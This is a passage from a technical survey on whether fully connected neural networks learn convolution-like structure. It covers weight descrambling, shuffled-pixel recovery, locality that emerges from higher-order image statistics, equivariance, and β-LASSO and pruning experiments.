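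The paper's last example is a network that removes noise from speech. Its input lists the strength of 129 frequencies at each of eight successive moments. There is no reason to expect such a list to be smooth, so the paper instead uses the rotation that maximises ‖diag(PW)‖², the sum of the squared diagonal entries, which makes the outputs resemble the inputs as closely as possible. About half of the matrix's norm moved to the main diagonal, where it forms a soft low-pass filter, and the rest gathered on other diagonals that connect different moments. Even before descrambling, the rows showed a faint repetition every 129 entries. The layer seems to treat the eight moments alike, which is the nearest the paper comes to finding a repeated function, but the paper averages the eight blocks without testing whether they compute the same thing.

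### The exact solution, and what it puts into the picture

Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2024), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, show that the smoothness problem needs no gradual search. They rewrite the roughness as Tr(PᵀDᵀDP SSᵀ), where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. This is an instance of the Brockett function, which is familiar from the problem of matching two graphs. Its minimum is at

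P = T Uᵀ

The columns of U are the principal components of the hidden signals, the patterns that account for most of their variation, ordered from strongest to weakest. The columns of T are the waves that belong to D, smoothest first. P turns the strongest hidden pattern into a constant, the next two into the slowest waves, and so on.

The solution has this form because the total roughness is the sum of each pattern's strength times the roughness of the wave assigned to it. With strengths 9, 4 and 1 and roughnesses 0, 1 and 4, pairing stronger patterns with smoother waves gives a total of 8, and reversing the order gives 40.

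Sule and colleagues computed P for DEERNet's first layer in four ways, three by gradual optimisation and one directly from the formula. The four versions of P differed visibly but gave almost the same PW₁. In the raw weights, 79% of the norm lay outside a central band of output frequencies, from −10 to 10. Gradual optimisation reduced this to between 5% and 8%, and the formula reduced it to 1%. They take the sharper cutoff as a reason to prefer the formula.

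Some of that cutoff may come from the sorting itself. They prove that if the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable, then PW₁ tends to TΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths from the SVD of W₁ and V its input patterns. The hidden side of the matrix then consists of the waves in T, which the analyst's choice of D determines. If a layer has 21 strong components and the rest are negligible, the method matches the strong ones with the constant and the two waves at each frequency from 1 to 10, so a clean cutoff appears at frequency 10 whatever the layer does. Nearly the same result holds for signals in heavy noise.

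The descrambled weights can also reflect the training data, because P depends on them. If W₁ is an untrained random rotation, the formula gives PW₁ = TUₓᵀ, where the columns of Uₓ are the principal components of the recordings. The random weights cancel out. An analyst would see an orderly matrix and might credit the network with structure that comes entirely from the data. Descrambling an untrained copy of the network would therefore be a useful control.

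Sule and colleagues prove a related result for an idealised two-layer linear network, given suitable data and starting weights. After training, descrambling the first layer reveals the principal components of the inputs, while the second layer reflects the random starting weights.

DEERNet's cubic curve appears even without descrambling. Sule and colleagues compared the input patterns in the SVD of the trained W₁ with those of the equation that generates DEER signals, and found cubic streaks in the Fourier transforms of both, though the network's were noisier. The network's input patterns come from its weights alone, so descrambling did not create the curve. Sule and colleagues suggest that the first layer acts as an approximate inverse of the physical process, in which case it need not contain a separate operation that rescales frequencies.

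The match with Chebyshev polynomials is a little worse. Sule and colleagues found that the top five principal components of the second layer's output look like a family of polynomials. But when they compared the components with the first 20 Chebyshev polynomials, each component overlapped with several neighbouring polynomials.

### Does the method recover a convolution?

Sule and colleagues report a result close to the puzzle of the shuffled matrix. Suppose that W is a convolution on a ring, with the filter moving one step at a time, and that its inputs are whitened. They state that descrambling then gives PW = ΠᵀW, where Π is a permutation. The method would thus make a convolutional layer easier to understand by reordering its neurons.

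The proof starts from the correlations between the hidden signals, which equal WWᵀ for whitened inputs. Because W is a convolution on a ring, the principal components are the waves in T, but ordered by how strongly the filter responds to them. A permutation Π converts the order in T into this one, so U = TΠ. The formula for the solution then gives P = TUᵀ = TΠᵀTᵀ, which the proof simplifies to Πᵀ on the grounds that TTᵀ = I.

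That last step fails in general because Πᵀ is between the two matrices that are supposed to cancel. Π reorders frequencies, and translating that reordering back into neurons usually mixes the neurons.

The edge-detecting filter (−1, 2, −1) is a counterexample. It gives zero for a constant input, so the constant pattern is the weakest in the hidden signals. The method has to turn this pattern into the fastest wave by reordering neurons, which is impossible because reordering equal values leaves them unchanged.

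The blurring filter (1, 2, 1) is more promising. Its response falls steadily as the frequency rises, so the patterns are already in the right order and P = I is a solution. If someone shuffles the neurons first, the permutation that undoes the shuffle is also a solution. But there are infinitely many others, because at almost every frequency a sine wave and a cosine wave have the same strength and roughness, and P can rotate each such pair by any angle without changing the score. Most choices of angle spread the three filter values over the whole ring.

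These angles are the phases that Amey and colleagues set aside as insignificant. They don't affect which frequencies a layer passes, but recovering a local filter requires them. Smoothness alone doesn't determine them, so the search would need a further condition, such as requiring P to be a permutation or PW to have few non-zero weights. The proposition also assumes the convolution is already in its natural order, so even a correct proof wouldn't have tested recovery.

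### Putting shuffled pixels back

The order of the inputs is much easier to recover when they are pixels of natural images. Earlier researchers had conjectured that specifying the two-dimensional layout of an image would take a huge amount of information. Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (2007) by treating each image as a list of pixels in an unknown order, which was the same for every image.

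Their method starts from the correlation ρ between the brightness of two pixels across many images, and converts it into a distance:

d = √(−log |ρ|)

A correlation of 0.9 between two pixels gives a distance of 0.32, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 1.52. The distance depends on the absolute value of the correlation because two pixels on either side of an edge may vary in opposite directions and still be neighbours. These distances are reliable only for pixels that are close together. The Isomap algorithm therefore links each pixel to its four nearest neighbours, measures longer distances along the shortest path through the links, and finds positions in the plane that fit all the distances as well as possible.

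Once the recovered layout was aligned with the true one, the typical error on 27 by 27 pixel photographs of objects was 9.25 pixels with 10 images, 1.68 with 100 and 1.13 with 2,000. A small number of images is enough partly because each one carries information about all 265,356 pairs of pixels. For handwritten digits, the border pixels had to be left out because they hardly vary and would have made the layout fold onto itself. The method also recovered the layout of time and frequency in recordings of blues music.

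Later work extended the idea. *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations* (2023) used a different layout algorithm, t-SNE, to reconstruct shuffled images from correlations. *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* restored shuffled handwritten digits on which the best earlier method reached correlations of only 0.790 and 0.702 at the same two image sizes. The new method also succeeded after every pixel was split into eight bits and all the bits were shuffled together, with correlations of about 0.94.

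The same paper applied its method to 110 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at striped patterns. The method used only the firing rates to place the responses on a circle, which matched the orientation of the stripes with a circular correlation of 0.851, compared with 0.551 for Isomap. This is encouraging for hidden layers, where an analyst also has the neurons' activity but does not know the structure underlying it.

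An analyst may not need the activity to reorder an unrolled convolution. If the filter (1, 2, 3) from the shuffled 4 by 4 matrix is applied to a longer signal, the rows of neighbouring neurons away from the edges have a cosine similarity of 8/14, or 0.57. The similarity is 0.21 for neurons two steps apart and zero for more distant ones. Shuffling the columns changes none of these numbers, so the analyst can recover the order of the neurons, up to a reversal, without knowing the order of the inputs.

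This shortcut doesn't work for every filter. With the filter (−1, 0, 1), neighbouring neurons share no inputs, so the layer splits into two interleaved chains, which the analyst can't connect using the weights alone. In a layer with many filters, the analyst also has to decide whether two neurons are similar because they apply the same filter at neighbouring positions or different filters at the same position.

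### The test that is still missing

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the complete test of unrolling a trained convolutional network, shuffling its neurons and then recovering the convolution from the result. An informal write-up may exist, but the published experiments cover only parts of the task.

*Find the Lady* (2023) shuffles the neurons of trained networks and tries to restore their original order. In one example, two neurons have similar non-zero responses to the same input, but their weights are almost uncorrelated (a cosine similarity of −0.02). Weights can therefore distinguish neurons whose outputs look alike. But the original order in an ordinary layer is arbitrary, so restoring it would not by itself reveal a spatial layout or a shared filter.

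d'Ascoli and colleagues did the other half, the unrolling, but left the neurons in place, so they had nothing to recover. Their networks would still make good test material, because after the further training they are no longer pure convolutions. The best ones came from unrolling after about 20 of the 150 passes through the training data, and they classified images more accurately than the convolutional network they started from. The small weights outside the original windows had formed silhouettes of whole objects. Those weights were useless on their own, but accuracy rose considerably when they worked together with the filters. A method that recovered only the repeated filters from such a network would miss the part that made it better than a convolution.

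## Fully connected networks that learn convolution from their data

A fully connected network can also learn a convolution that nobody built into it. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt point out that fully connected image classifiers had developed local, shared filters only with pruning or special regularisation. They changed the data instead, by designing a task on which ordinary gradient descent produced such filters.

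### Coarse blotches and fine blotches

The network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image, and 100 hidden neurons with an S-shaped activation function. Ingrosso and Goldt fixed all the output weights at 1/100, so the output is the average of the hidden values, and training changes only the hidden layer.

The images are random blotches. A program first draws a Gaussian random number z for each pixel. Along a row or column, the correlation between two of these numbers at distance d is exp(−(d/ξ)²), where ξ is the correlation length. The network has to distinguish two classes of image, one with finer blotches (ξ is 0.1 times the image width, or 2.8 pixels) and one with coarser blotches (0.2 times the width, or 5.6 pixels). The images wrap around at the edges, so every position has the same statistics.

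Each number then becomes a pixel value by the formula

x = ψ(gz) / Z(g)

where ψ is an S-shaped function, g is the gain, and Z(g) keeps the variance at 1. If the gain is small, ψ is nearly a straight line and the image stays Gaussian. A large gain pushes most pixels towards one of two extreme values, which gives the blotches sharp edges.

Each training step used a new image, and the network reached more than 98% accuracy. About half of its hidden neurons detected coarse blotches, and their weights were close to zero except in one small region of the image. The other half detected fine blotches, and their weights formed overlapping waves across the whole image.

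A small patch of positive weights can detect coarse blotches because the pixels it covers tend to have similar values. Their sum is therefore typically further from zero than it is for fine blotches, where light and dark partly cancel. But weights forming a slow wave across the whole image could use the same difference, so the task alone doesn't explain why the neurons became local.

### Measuring locality, shared shape and tiling

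Ingrosso and Goldt looked for three signs of a convolution: the neurons should be local, share a filter, and together cover the input.

They measured locality by the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which physicists use to distinguish concentrated waves from spread-out ones:

IPR(w) = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

A neuron with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) has an IPR of 1, and one with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) has an IPR of 4/16, or 0.25. In general, a neuron with n equal weights and zeros elsewhere has an IPR of 1/n. A neuron with 784 inputs has an IPR of 0.04 if its weights form a patch of 25 equal values, and about 0.002 if they form a cosine wave across the whole image. During training, the IPR rose strongly for the localised neurons and stayed very small for the others.

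The IPR measures sparsity and does not depend on where the weights are. Twenty-five equal weights scattered over the image also give 0.04, so one has to look at the receptive field to see whether the large weights are neighbours.

To find neurons with the same filter at different positions, Ingrosso and Goldt took the Fourier transform of each neuron's weights. This splits the weights into waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. Moving a filter across the image changes only the phases, so they compared amplitudes. For two neurons k and l, with weights scaled to length 1, the distance is

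d = 1 − (1/D) Σ |ŵₖ| |ŵₗ|

where D is the number of inputs, ŵ is the Fourier transform, and the sum runs over all frequencies. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, then sorted the neurons. In a separate network with 200 hidden neurons and 20 by 20 images, it found two clusters, the localised neurons and the oscillatory ones.

A small distance doesn't guarantee a shared filter, because the phases also carry much of the filter's shape. On a ring of four inputs, the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, −½) have identical amplitudes at every frequency, so their distance is zero, although the IPR is 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The distance also treats a filter, its mirror image and its negative as the same. The clusters therefore need a direct check. Ingrosso and Goldt provide a small one by shifting five randomly chosen localised fields to a common centre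 and overlaying their plots.

Those five came from a network for one-dimensional signals with 100 samples and 301 hidden neurons, which also shows the tiling most clearly. Sorting the localised neurons by their centres shows that their fields cover the signal from end to end. In the 20 by 20 images, the centres were also spread over the whole image. For comparison, Ingrosso and Goldt trained convolutional networks on the one-dimensional task, with filters between 9 and 59 samples wide. The learned filters had similar shapes at every width and strongly resembled the localised fields of the fully connected network. This resemblance was judged from the plots, without a numerical score.

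The result depends somewhat on the set-up. Localised fields also appeared with ReLU and a different loss function, alongside fast and slow waves. In a network with 20 hidden neurons, fields stayed localised when Ingrosso and Goldt fixed the output weights, but when they trained those weights too, fields that had become localised early in training later developed oscillations.

### The same correlations without the edges

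To find out which property of the images was responsible, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its averages and the covariances between pairs of variables. They matched both to those of the original images after the S-shaped function was applied, so the two data sets differed only in statistics that involve more than two pixels at a time. Sharp edges depend on these higher-order statistics, and the Gaussian images look blurred.

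The network did only slightly worse on the Gaussian images, and its neurons again split evenly into detectors of coarse and fine blotches. None became local. All the weights formed waves, and the IPR stayed near zero throughout training. This control rules out the explanation that correlations between nearby pixels are enough to make neurons local.

The timing is also consistent with this. In a one-dimensional network with 400 inputs and eight hidden neurons, a theory that treats the data as Gaussian predicted the test error correctly for roughly the first 40,000 steps, then began to fail just as the receptive fields became local. The network seems to learn pairwise correlations before higher-order statistics.

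Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found the same order of learning on photographs of textures. They trained a two-layer fully connected network to tell cotton from lace in 16 by 16 patches, then tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. In images like these, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations and the phases carry the remaining structure, including edges. Early in training, the network did about as well on the swapped patches as on normal ones, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later, it did worse on the swapped patches than on normal ones.

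### How one neuron becomes local

A single neuron is enough to produce a localised field. Ingrosso and Goldt approximated its activation function by a cubic polynomial and averaged the training steps over all images, which gives an equation for how the weights change:

dw/dt = A w + c ΔT(w, w, w)

The matrix A is a combination of the two classes' covariance matrices. The table ΔT, averaged over the classes, holds the fourth-order cumulants, which measure how far groups of four pixels depart from Gaussian behaviour:

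ΔTᵢⱼₖₗ = ⟨xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ⟩ − CᵢⱼCₖₗ − CᵢₖCⱼₗ − CᵢₗCⱼₖ

The angle brackets mean an average over images, and C is the covariance. For a single pixel that is 1 or −1 equally often, the cumulant is 1 − 3 = −2. For Gaussian data, every entry of the cumulant is zero.

Gaussian data therefore leave only the term A w. Because every position has the same statistics, A is a convolution and doesn't mix frequencies. At the end of training, each frequency must either have disappeared from w or satisfy its own equation. There are far more equations than adjustable quantities, so only a few frequencies survive, and w is a sum of a few waves that spreads over the whole input.

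The cumulant term is harder to picture, since for a 28 by 28 image ΔT has 378 billion entries. Ingrosso and Goldt simplified it by tensor decomposition, which writes a large table as a sum of simple patterns, much as principal component analysis does for a covariance matrix. If the patterns are u₁, u₂ and so on, with strengths γ₁, γ₂ and so on, then

ΔT(w, w, w) = Σ γₖ (uₖ · w)³ uₖ

If cγₖ is positive, each pattern pulls the weights towards itself in proportion to the cube of its current overlap with them. If two equally strong patterns start with overlaps of 0.3 and 0.2, the first pulls 3.4 times as hard as the second, so its lead grows and the neuron settles on one pattern instead of a mixture.

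With sharp-edged images, the patterns in ΔT are localised bumps at different positions. As Ingrosso and Goldt raised the gain, the leading pattern and the neuron's weights became localised together. When they removed the cumulant term from the equation, the weights stayed spread out at every gain. When they varied the correlation length, the width of the neuron's receptive field changed with the width of the leading pattern, though the field was narrower.

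With enough data and enough patterns, the bumps tile the input just as the hidden neurons do. In a sense, the convolution is already in the statistics of the images, and training copies it into the weights. The equation explains why a neuron settles in one place, but not why different neurons settle in different places. Ingrosso and Goldt suspect that the neurons' weights effectively repel each other during training, but they leave the question open.

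The method also needs a lot of data, because fourth-order statistics are noisy in small samples. The 200-neuron network trained on a set of 40 million images. Ricci and colleagues prove that if only the phases distinguish the classes and all frequencies are equally strong, a single neuron with N inputs may need on the order of N³ examples. Low frequencies are much stronger in natural images, and their experiments and calculations suggest that this greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Mori and Weber cite a 2021 proof that fully connected networks need quadratically more examples than convolutional networks on some tasks.

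### Not every departure from Gaussian data will do

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out more precisely which statistics matter. They derived an equation for the early training of a single ReLU neuron on the same kind of task. In that equation, a function they call the amplifier acts on a smoothed and rescaled copy of the weights. If the amplifier rises faster than a straight line, regions with large weights outgrow the rest and a bump forms. Otherwise the weights form waves or stay flat.

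The shape of the amplifier depends on the distribution of single pixel values. For Gaussian pixels, its output is exactly proportional to its input, so raising the input from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the output by 4. If every pixel is 1 or −1, the same change multiplies the output by about 5.1. Lufkin and colleagues compare distributions by their excess kurtosis, which is ⟨x⁴⟩/⟨x²⟩² − 3 for a variable with mean zero. It is 0 for a Gaussian, −2 for two-valued pixels (the lowest possible value), and positive for distributions with many extreme values. They claim that sufficiently negative excess kurtosis produces localised fields and sufficiently positive excess kurtosis prevents them.

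They tested the claim on two families of synthetic data, with 30 random starts at each setting. The IPR was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to 0 when it was positive, almost regardless of the start. For two-valued pixels, the equation also predicted the exact position of the bump in 26 of 28 runs, but was far off in the other two. Networks with ten hidden neurons mostly behaved the same way, although some neurons did not become local when the output weights were trainable.

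Higher-order statistics do not always cause local fields. Lufkin and colleagues prove that a single neuron learns a sine wave for a wide class of non-Gaussian distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. In their theoretical model, Ricci and colleagues placed the non-Gaussian signal in the phase of one frequency, and the neuron's weights converged to waves of that frequency.

All these conditions come from synthetic data, and the neurons in Lufkin and colleagues' networks don't develop the preference for edges at a particular angle that is common in real image classifiers. Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) found some support in photographs. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, repeated pruning gave fully connected networks local fields when the networks were trained on small photographs, but not on Gaussian images with the same averages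 and covariances.

Locality can have a different cause in other kinds of network. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* attributes locality in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, to statistics of the training images. According to *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026), the relevant statistics are correlations between pixels. This needn't contradict the Gaussian control, because a diffusion model has an output for every pixel, and "local" means that the output depends mainly on nearby inputs, whereas a hidden neuron in a classifier acquires a position only through training.

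### Must a shift-invariant network contain copies?

Moving a blotchy image sideways doesn't change its class, so an ideal network for Ingrosso and Goldt's task would give the same answer after any shift. This invariance is a special case of equivariance. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an equivariant network's function determines its weights, up to relabelling the neurons and similar changes that don't affect the output, then every layer is equivariant too. Transforming the input then makes the hidden neurons exchange activations. For shifts, this means that each localised filter must have copies at the other positions.

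The 100-neuron network is too small to meet this condition exactly. A localised filter has 784 possible positions in a 28 by 28 image that wraps around, and only about 50 of the neurons were localised. At best, those neurons could be exactly symmetric under larger shifts, such as four pixels, which require 49 positions. The one-dimensional network has 301 neurons for 100 positions, which is enough for a copy of the filter at every position.

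Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated their theorem with mirror symmetry instead of shifts. They trained small fully connected networks on colour photographs and, in the second half of training, penalized them for responding differently to an image and its mirror image. Networks with the S-shaped tanh activation developed symmetric filters and pairs of mirrored filters, some with opposite signs. In the classifier, a linear map predicted the first layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original with a typical error of 8%. The error was 48% for inputs turned upside down, which the penalty did not cover.

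The theorem is less certain to hold for ReLU. Because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, a pair of neurons can pass a signal through unchanged, so a layer can preserve a symmetry without containing the expected copies. Networks with GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that satisfies the same identity, learned many such pairs.

The theorem also leaves open whether training will produce a symmetric network. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained networks on handwritten digits in eight rotations, but left out the upright pose of one digit. Fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks all recognised the missing pose much less accurately than ordinary test images, even though the training set included the other nine digits in every pose. Accuracy improved when the rotations were closer together, so that the training set included poses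 similar to the missing one.

This suggests why Ingrosso and Goldt's task works so well. Every part of the image has the same statistics, so each neuron can learn the filter from its own patch alone. In ordinary photographs, where the sky is usually at the top, copies of the filter could easily be missing at some positions or differ between them.

### From localised neurons to a recovered filter

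The trained weight matrix resembles the puzzle of the shuffled convolution, except that Ingrosso and Goldt knew each pixel's position. Shuffling the pixels would leave the IPR unchanged but make the Fourier distance and the centres of the receptive fields meaningless. Le Roux and colleagues' method should be able to restore the grid for these images. An analyst could then order the localised neurons by their centres and use the clusters to propose which ones share a filter.

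That would find repeated functions as approximate, single-neuron copies, but it would not yet give the short description of a convolution. Ingrosso and Goldt don't reduce the localised fields to a single filter with a list of positions, or check whether the network still works when that filter replaces all of them. Such a description would also leave out the oscillatory half of the layer. They also don't use ablation to test whether the two halves are separate modules.

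A second hidden layer would be harder, because its inputs are neurons and have no known grid. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) gives a test that doesn't need a grid. They feed a network a set of images and then the same images transformed, mostly by 90° rotations. They score each layer by comparing how similar its activations are for every pair of images before and after the transformation. If the layer is equivariant and the transformation only rotates or relabels its activations, the two sets of similarities match and the score is 1. Adding transformed images to the training data usually raised the score.

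A score below 1 rules out this kind of equivariance, but a layer can score 1 without being a convolution. For example, a layer that multiplies the vector of 784 pixel values by a random rotation matrix preserves every similarity and so scores 1 for shifts, but its weights contain no local filter.

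## Training a fully connected network towards local connections and shared weights

Ingrosso and Goldt obtained local filters by designing the data. Between 2019 and 2021, other researchers looked for convolution-like structure in networks trained on ordinary photographs. They changed the training instead of the data, by penalising weights, pruning them repeatedly, or starting from a convolution and then removing its constraints. Later methods learn the weight-sharing rule during training.

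### What locality and sharing each contribute

In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020), Neyshabur first measured how much depth, locality and weight sharing contribute to a convolutional network's performance. The study used a shallow network with one convolutional layer and a deep one with eight, each followed by two fully connected layers. Each network also had a locally connected and a fully connected version.

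The shallow network's convolutional layer applies about 150 filters to colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The filters are 9 by 9 pixels and move two pixels at a time, so the layer has about 38,400 neurons. It has about 36,000 free weights as a convolution, 9.3 million if each neuron has its own local filter, and 118 million if the layer is fully connected.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the shallow fully connected network classified 78.6% of test images correctly. The locally connected version reached 85.9% and the convolutional one 87.1%. The corresponding deep networks reached 63.6%, 86.1% and 89.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from locality, as it did on the other two data sets.

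Sharing mattered more in the deep networks, which have more layers to share weights in. It added 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.6 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Depth hardly helped the locally connected networks and harmed the fully connected ones. The comparison between depths isn't quite fair, because Neyshabur gave every fully connected version about 256 million weights, which left the deep convolutional network with 1.45 million and the shallow one with 138 million. A theoretical counterpart to these experiments, *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024), separates the three kinds of network by the number of training examples they need.

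### When does sharing shorten the description?

Neyshabur used description length to decide what the training should favour. Suppose a network has n weights that take only k distinct values, each stored in b bits, and a list g states which value each weight takes. Neyshabur proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

test error ≤ training error + √((kb + |g| + log(2n/δ)) / 2m)

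where |g| is the length of the list in bits. Using fewer distinct values makes kb smaller, but sharing also has to be described, and that cost is in |g|.

Without a simple rule, the list has to specify each non-zero weight separately. In the shallow network's first layer, identifying one of 118 million weights takes about 27 bits, and specifying which of 36,000 shared values it has takes another 15. Giving the weight its own 16-bit value instead would take only one more bit. Sharing shortens the description substantially only if a rule such as "slide the filter across the image" generates the whole pattern. Neyshabur concluded that pushing weights towards similar values would not help by itself, left sharing for future work, and focused on making most weights zero.

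The bound is only a rough guide for networks of this size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so storing 36,000 values at 16 bits each already makes the square-root term about 2.4, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

### β-LASSO step by step

LASSO is a standard statistical method that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Neyshabur's version, β-LASSO, adds a cutoff. Each training step has two parts:

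1. Move the weights to reduce the training loss f and the penalty: θ ← θ − η(∇f + λ sign(θ)).
2. Set every weight with |θ| < βλ to zero.

Here θ is a weight, η the learning rate, λ the strength of the penalty, and β the size of the cutoff relative to λ. Neyshabur used β = 50, a starting learning rate of 0.1, and several values of λ, including 0.00001. With that λ and the starting learning rate, the penalty moves each weight towards zero by 0.000001 per step, and the cutoff is 0.0005. A weight of 0.001 that has no effect on the loss reaches the cutoff after about 500 steps and then becomes zero.

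A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again if a single step moves it by at least 0.0005, which requires a gradient of at least 0.005. The required gradient grows later in training as the learning rate falls. With β = 0 there is no cutoff, so an unneeded weight fluctuates around zero instead of staying at zero.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. SVHN is a set of images of house numbers cut from street photographs. The last row is for a more conventional network with two hidden layers of equal size.

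| Network | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow convolutional | Ordinary | 87.05 | 62.51 | 93.38 |
| Shallow locally connected | Ordinary | 85.86 | 62.03 | 93.98 |
| Shallow fully connected | β-LASSO, β = 50 | 85.19 | 59.56 | 94.07 |
| Shallow fully connected | β-LASSO, β = 0 | 82.45 | 55.58 | 93.80 |
| Shallow fully connected | Ordinary | 78.63 | 51.43 | 91.80 |
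| Equal hidden layers | Ordinary | 75.12 | 50.75 | 86.02 |

β-LASSO closed about three quarters of the gap between the shallow fully connected and convolutional networks on both CIFAR sets, and all of it on SVHN. The best earlier result that Neyshabur found for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 was 78.62%. The new accuracies were similar to those of the best convolutional networks in 2013.

The algorithm never uses pixel positions, so it would do equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. Any locality in the result must come from the images and the task.

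### The surviving weights are local, but are they shared?

After ordinary training, the first-layer filters were dense, although neighbouring weights tended to be similar. After β-LASSO, most of each filter's remaining weights lay in one small region of the image, often with gaps between them. Neyshabur suggests that directly adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information, so a filter with gaps covers a larger area with the same number of weights. The evidence is pictures of filters chosen at random from those with at least 20 non-zero weights. The paper gives no numerical score for locality.

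Neyshabur didn't test whether filters at different positions were the same, but the number of surviving weights suggests that many copies are missing. By Neyshabur's account, the first layer kept about 36,000 non-zero weights, only slightly more than the convolution has free weights. That is enough to give 20 weights each to only about 1,800 of the 38,400 neurons. An unrolled convolution with 150 filters of 20 weights would need 768,000 non-zero weights, because it repeats every filter at 256 positions. The penalty applies to each copy separately, so it favours removing copies the network can do without. β-LASSO therefore encourages local connections but discourages repeating every filter at every position.

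In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) obtained local filters by deleting weights. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 1.3 million photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, in 1,000 classes. They then deleted the smallest 30% of the weights in each layer, returned the rest to their values from early in the first training run, and trained again. After 13 rounds, about 1% of the weights remained, or 31 per first-layer neuron on average. Accuracy had risen from under 9% to over 12%, which is low but above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

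Pellegrini and Biroli measured locality by recording the distance between every pair of pixels that still fed the same neuron. Most pairs were close together, unlike in a control with randomly deleted weights. Pairs aligned horizontally or vertically were especially common. When they rotated the photographs by 20°, these directions rotated too, so they came from the photographs and not from the pixel grid. Removing the neurons with the most remaining inputs reduced accuracy much more than removing the others.

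Very similar filters appeared at different places in the image, even though the training had not used shifted copies of the photographs. Some second-layer neurons combined similar features from nearby positions, as a convolutional network does. This is better evidence of repetition than β-LASSO provides, but Pellegrini and Biroli judged the similarity by eye. They note that their model can't reproduce weight sharing itself. Pruning only determines which connections remain, and nothing makes their values equal.

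The local filters also depended on the labels. Pellegrini and Biroli merged the 1,000 classes into ten, either by meaning ("dog", "device") or arbitrarily. The network reached 36% accuracy on the meaningful classes and at best 13% on the arbitrary ones, which it mostly had to memorise. Pruning produced local filters only for the meaningful classes. Locality also disappeared with a much smaller training set. So an analyst can't assume that a network trained on photographs contains local filters, even if the photographs have the right statistics.

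Pellegrini and Biroli shifted every training image at random, with wrapping at the edges, which made all positions statistically alike. This didn't produce a cleaner convolution either. Nearby pixels still tended to feed the same neuron, but the surviving connections formed a variety of stripes and repeating patches rather than copies of one small filter.

### Separate filters trained on shifted images

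Training a locally connected network is a more direct test of whether weight sharing develops, because locality is already built in. A brain can hardly keep distant connections equal, so Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019) asked in *Learning in the Machine* whether vision needs weight sharing at all. They trained locally connected and convolutional networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, shifting the training images by random amounts.

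Training on shifted images exposes the separate filters at each position to similar patterns, which should partly make up for their not sharing weights. The locally connected network recognised 37% of shifted test digits when trained without shifted images, and 98.5% when trained on shifts of up to 30% of the image size. On unshifted digits, the best results were 99.2% for the locally connected network and 99.3% for the convolutional one.

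Ott and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give weaker support to their conclusion that networks without weight sharing can match convolutional ones. The locally connected network reached 73.2% accuracy at best, compared with 67.1% for a convolutional network trained without shifted images and 77.4% for one trained with them. These results are consistent with Mori and Weber's later finding that separate filters can follow the same learning path as shared ones, but much more slowly.

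To look for weight sharing, they measured the average distance between filters at different positions in the networks trained on digits. The distance fell during training when the images were shifted, and fell further with larger shifts. It grew when the images were left unshifted or were rotated instead. Filters at nearby positions were more alike than filters further apart.

These results suggest approximate sharing, but the distance between filters could also have fallen because all the weights became smaller. Adding very strong noise to the images also reduced the distance somewhat, and there is no obvious reason why noise would make the filters copies of each other. Dividing each filter by its length before comparing would help to separate the two explanations. The comparison also has to match filters across positions, because the first layer has 32 filters at every position and nothing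 makes filter 5 at one position correspond to filter 5 at the next.

### Starting as a convolution and removing the constraint

d'Ascoli and colleagues approached the question from the opposite direction, with a network whose filters were shared exactly. Its three convolutional layers had 64 filters each, and it reached about 72% on CIFAR-10 after 150 passes through the training data. They turned copies saved along the way into fully connected networks and trained each one for another 100 passes.

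They measured how far each network moved from a convolution by the ratio

δ = ‖weights outside the original windows‖ / ‖all weights‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. At conversion δ is 0, and its ceiling of 8% means that the new weights contributed less than 1% of the sum of squares. The later the conversion, the smaller δ was. The figure of 97% for an ordinary fully connected network is less telling than it looks. Such a network starts with random weights everywhere, and far more of them lie outside the windows than inside.

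There is no similar number for weight sharing, and the evidence that the filters hardly changed consists of pictures. The learning rate after conversion was also a tenth of the earlier one, which may have limited how much the weights changed.

The ordinary fully connected network reached 55% to 58% accuracy. A network converted before any training reached about 62.5%, so starting with local, repeated weights helped even though they were random. Networks converted after about 20 passes were the most accurate, and those converted at the end stayed as accurate as the finished convolutional network. No converted network fell back to the ordinary network's accuracy. d'Ascoli and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network, AlexNet, on CIFAR-100.

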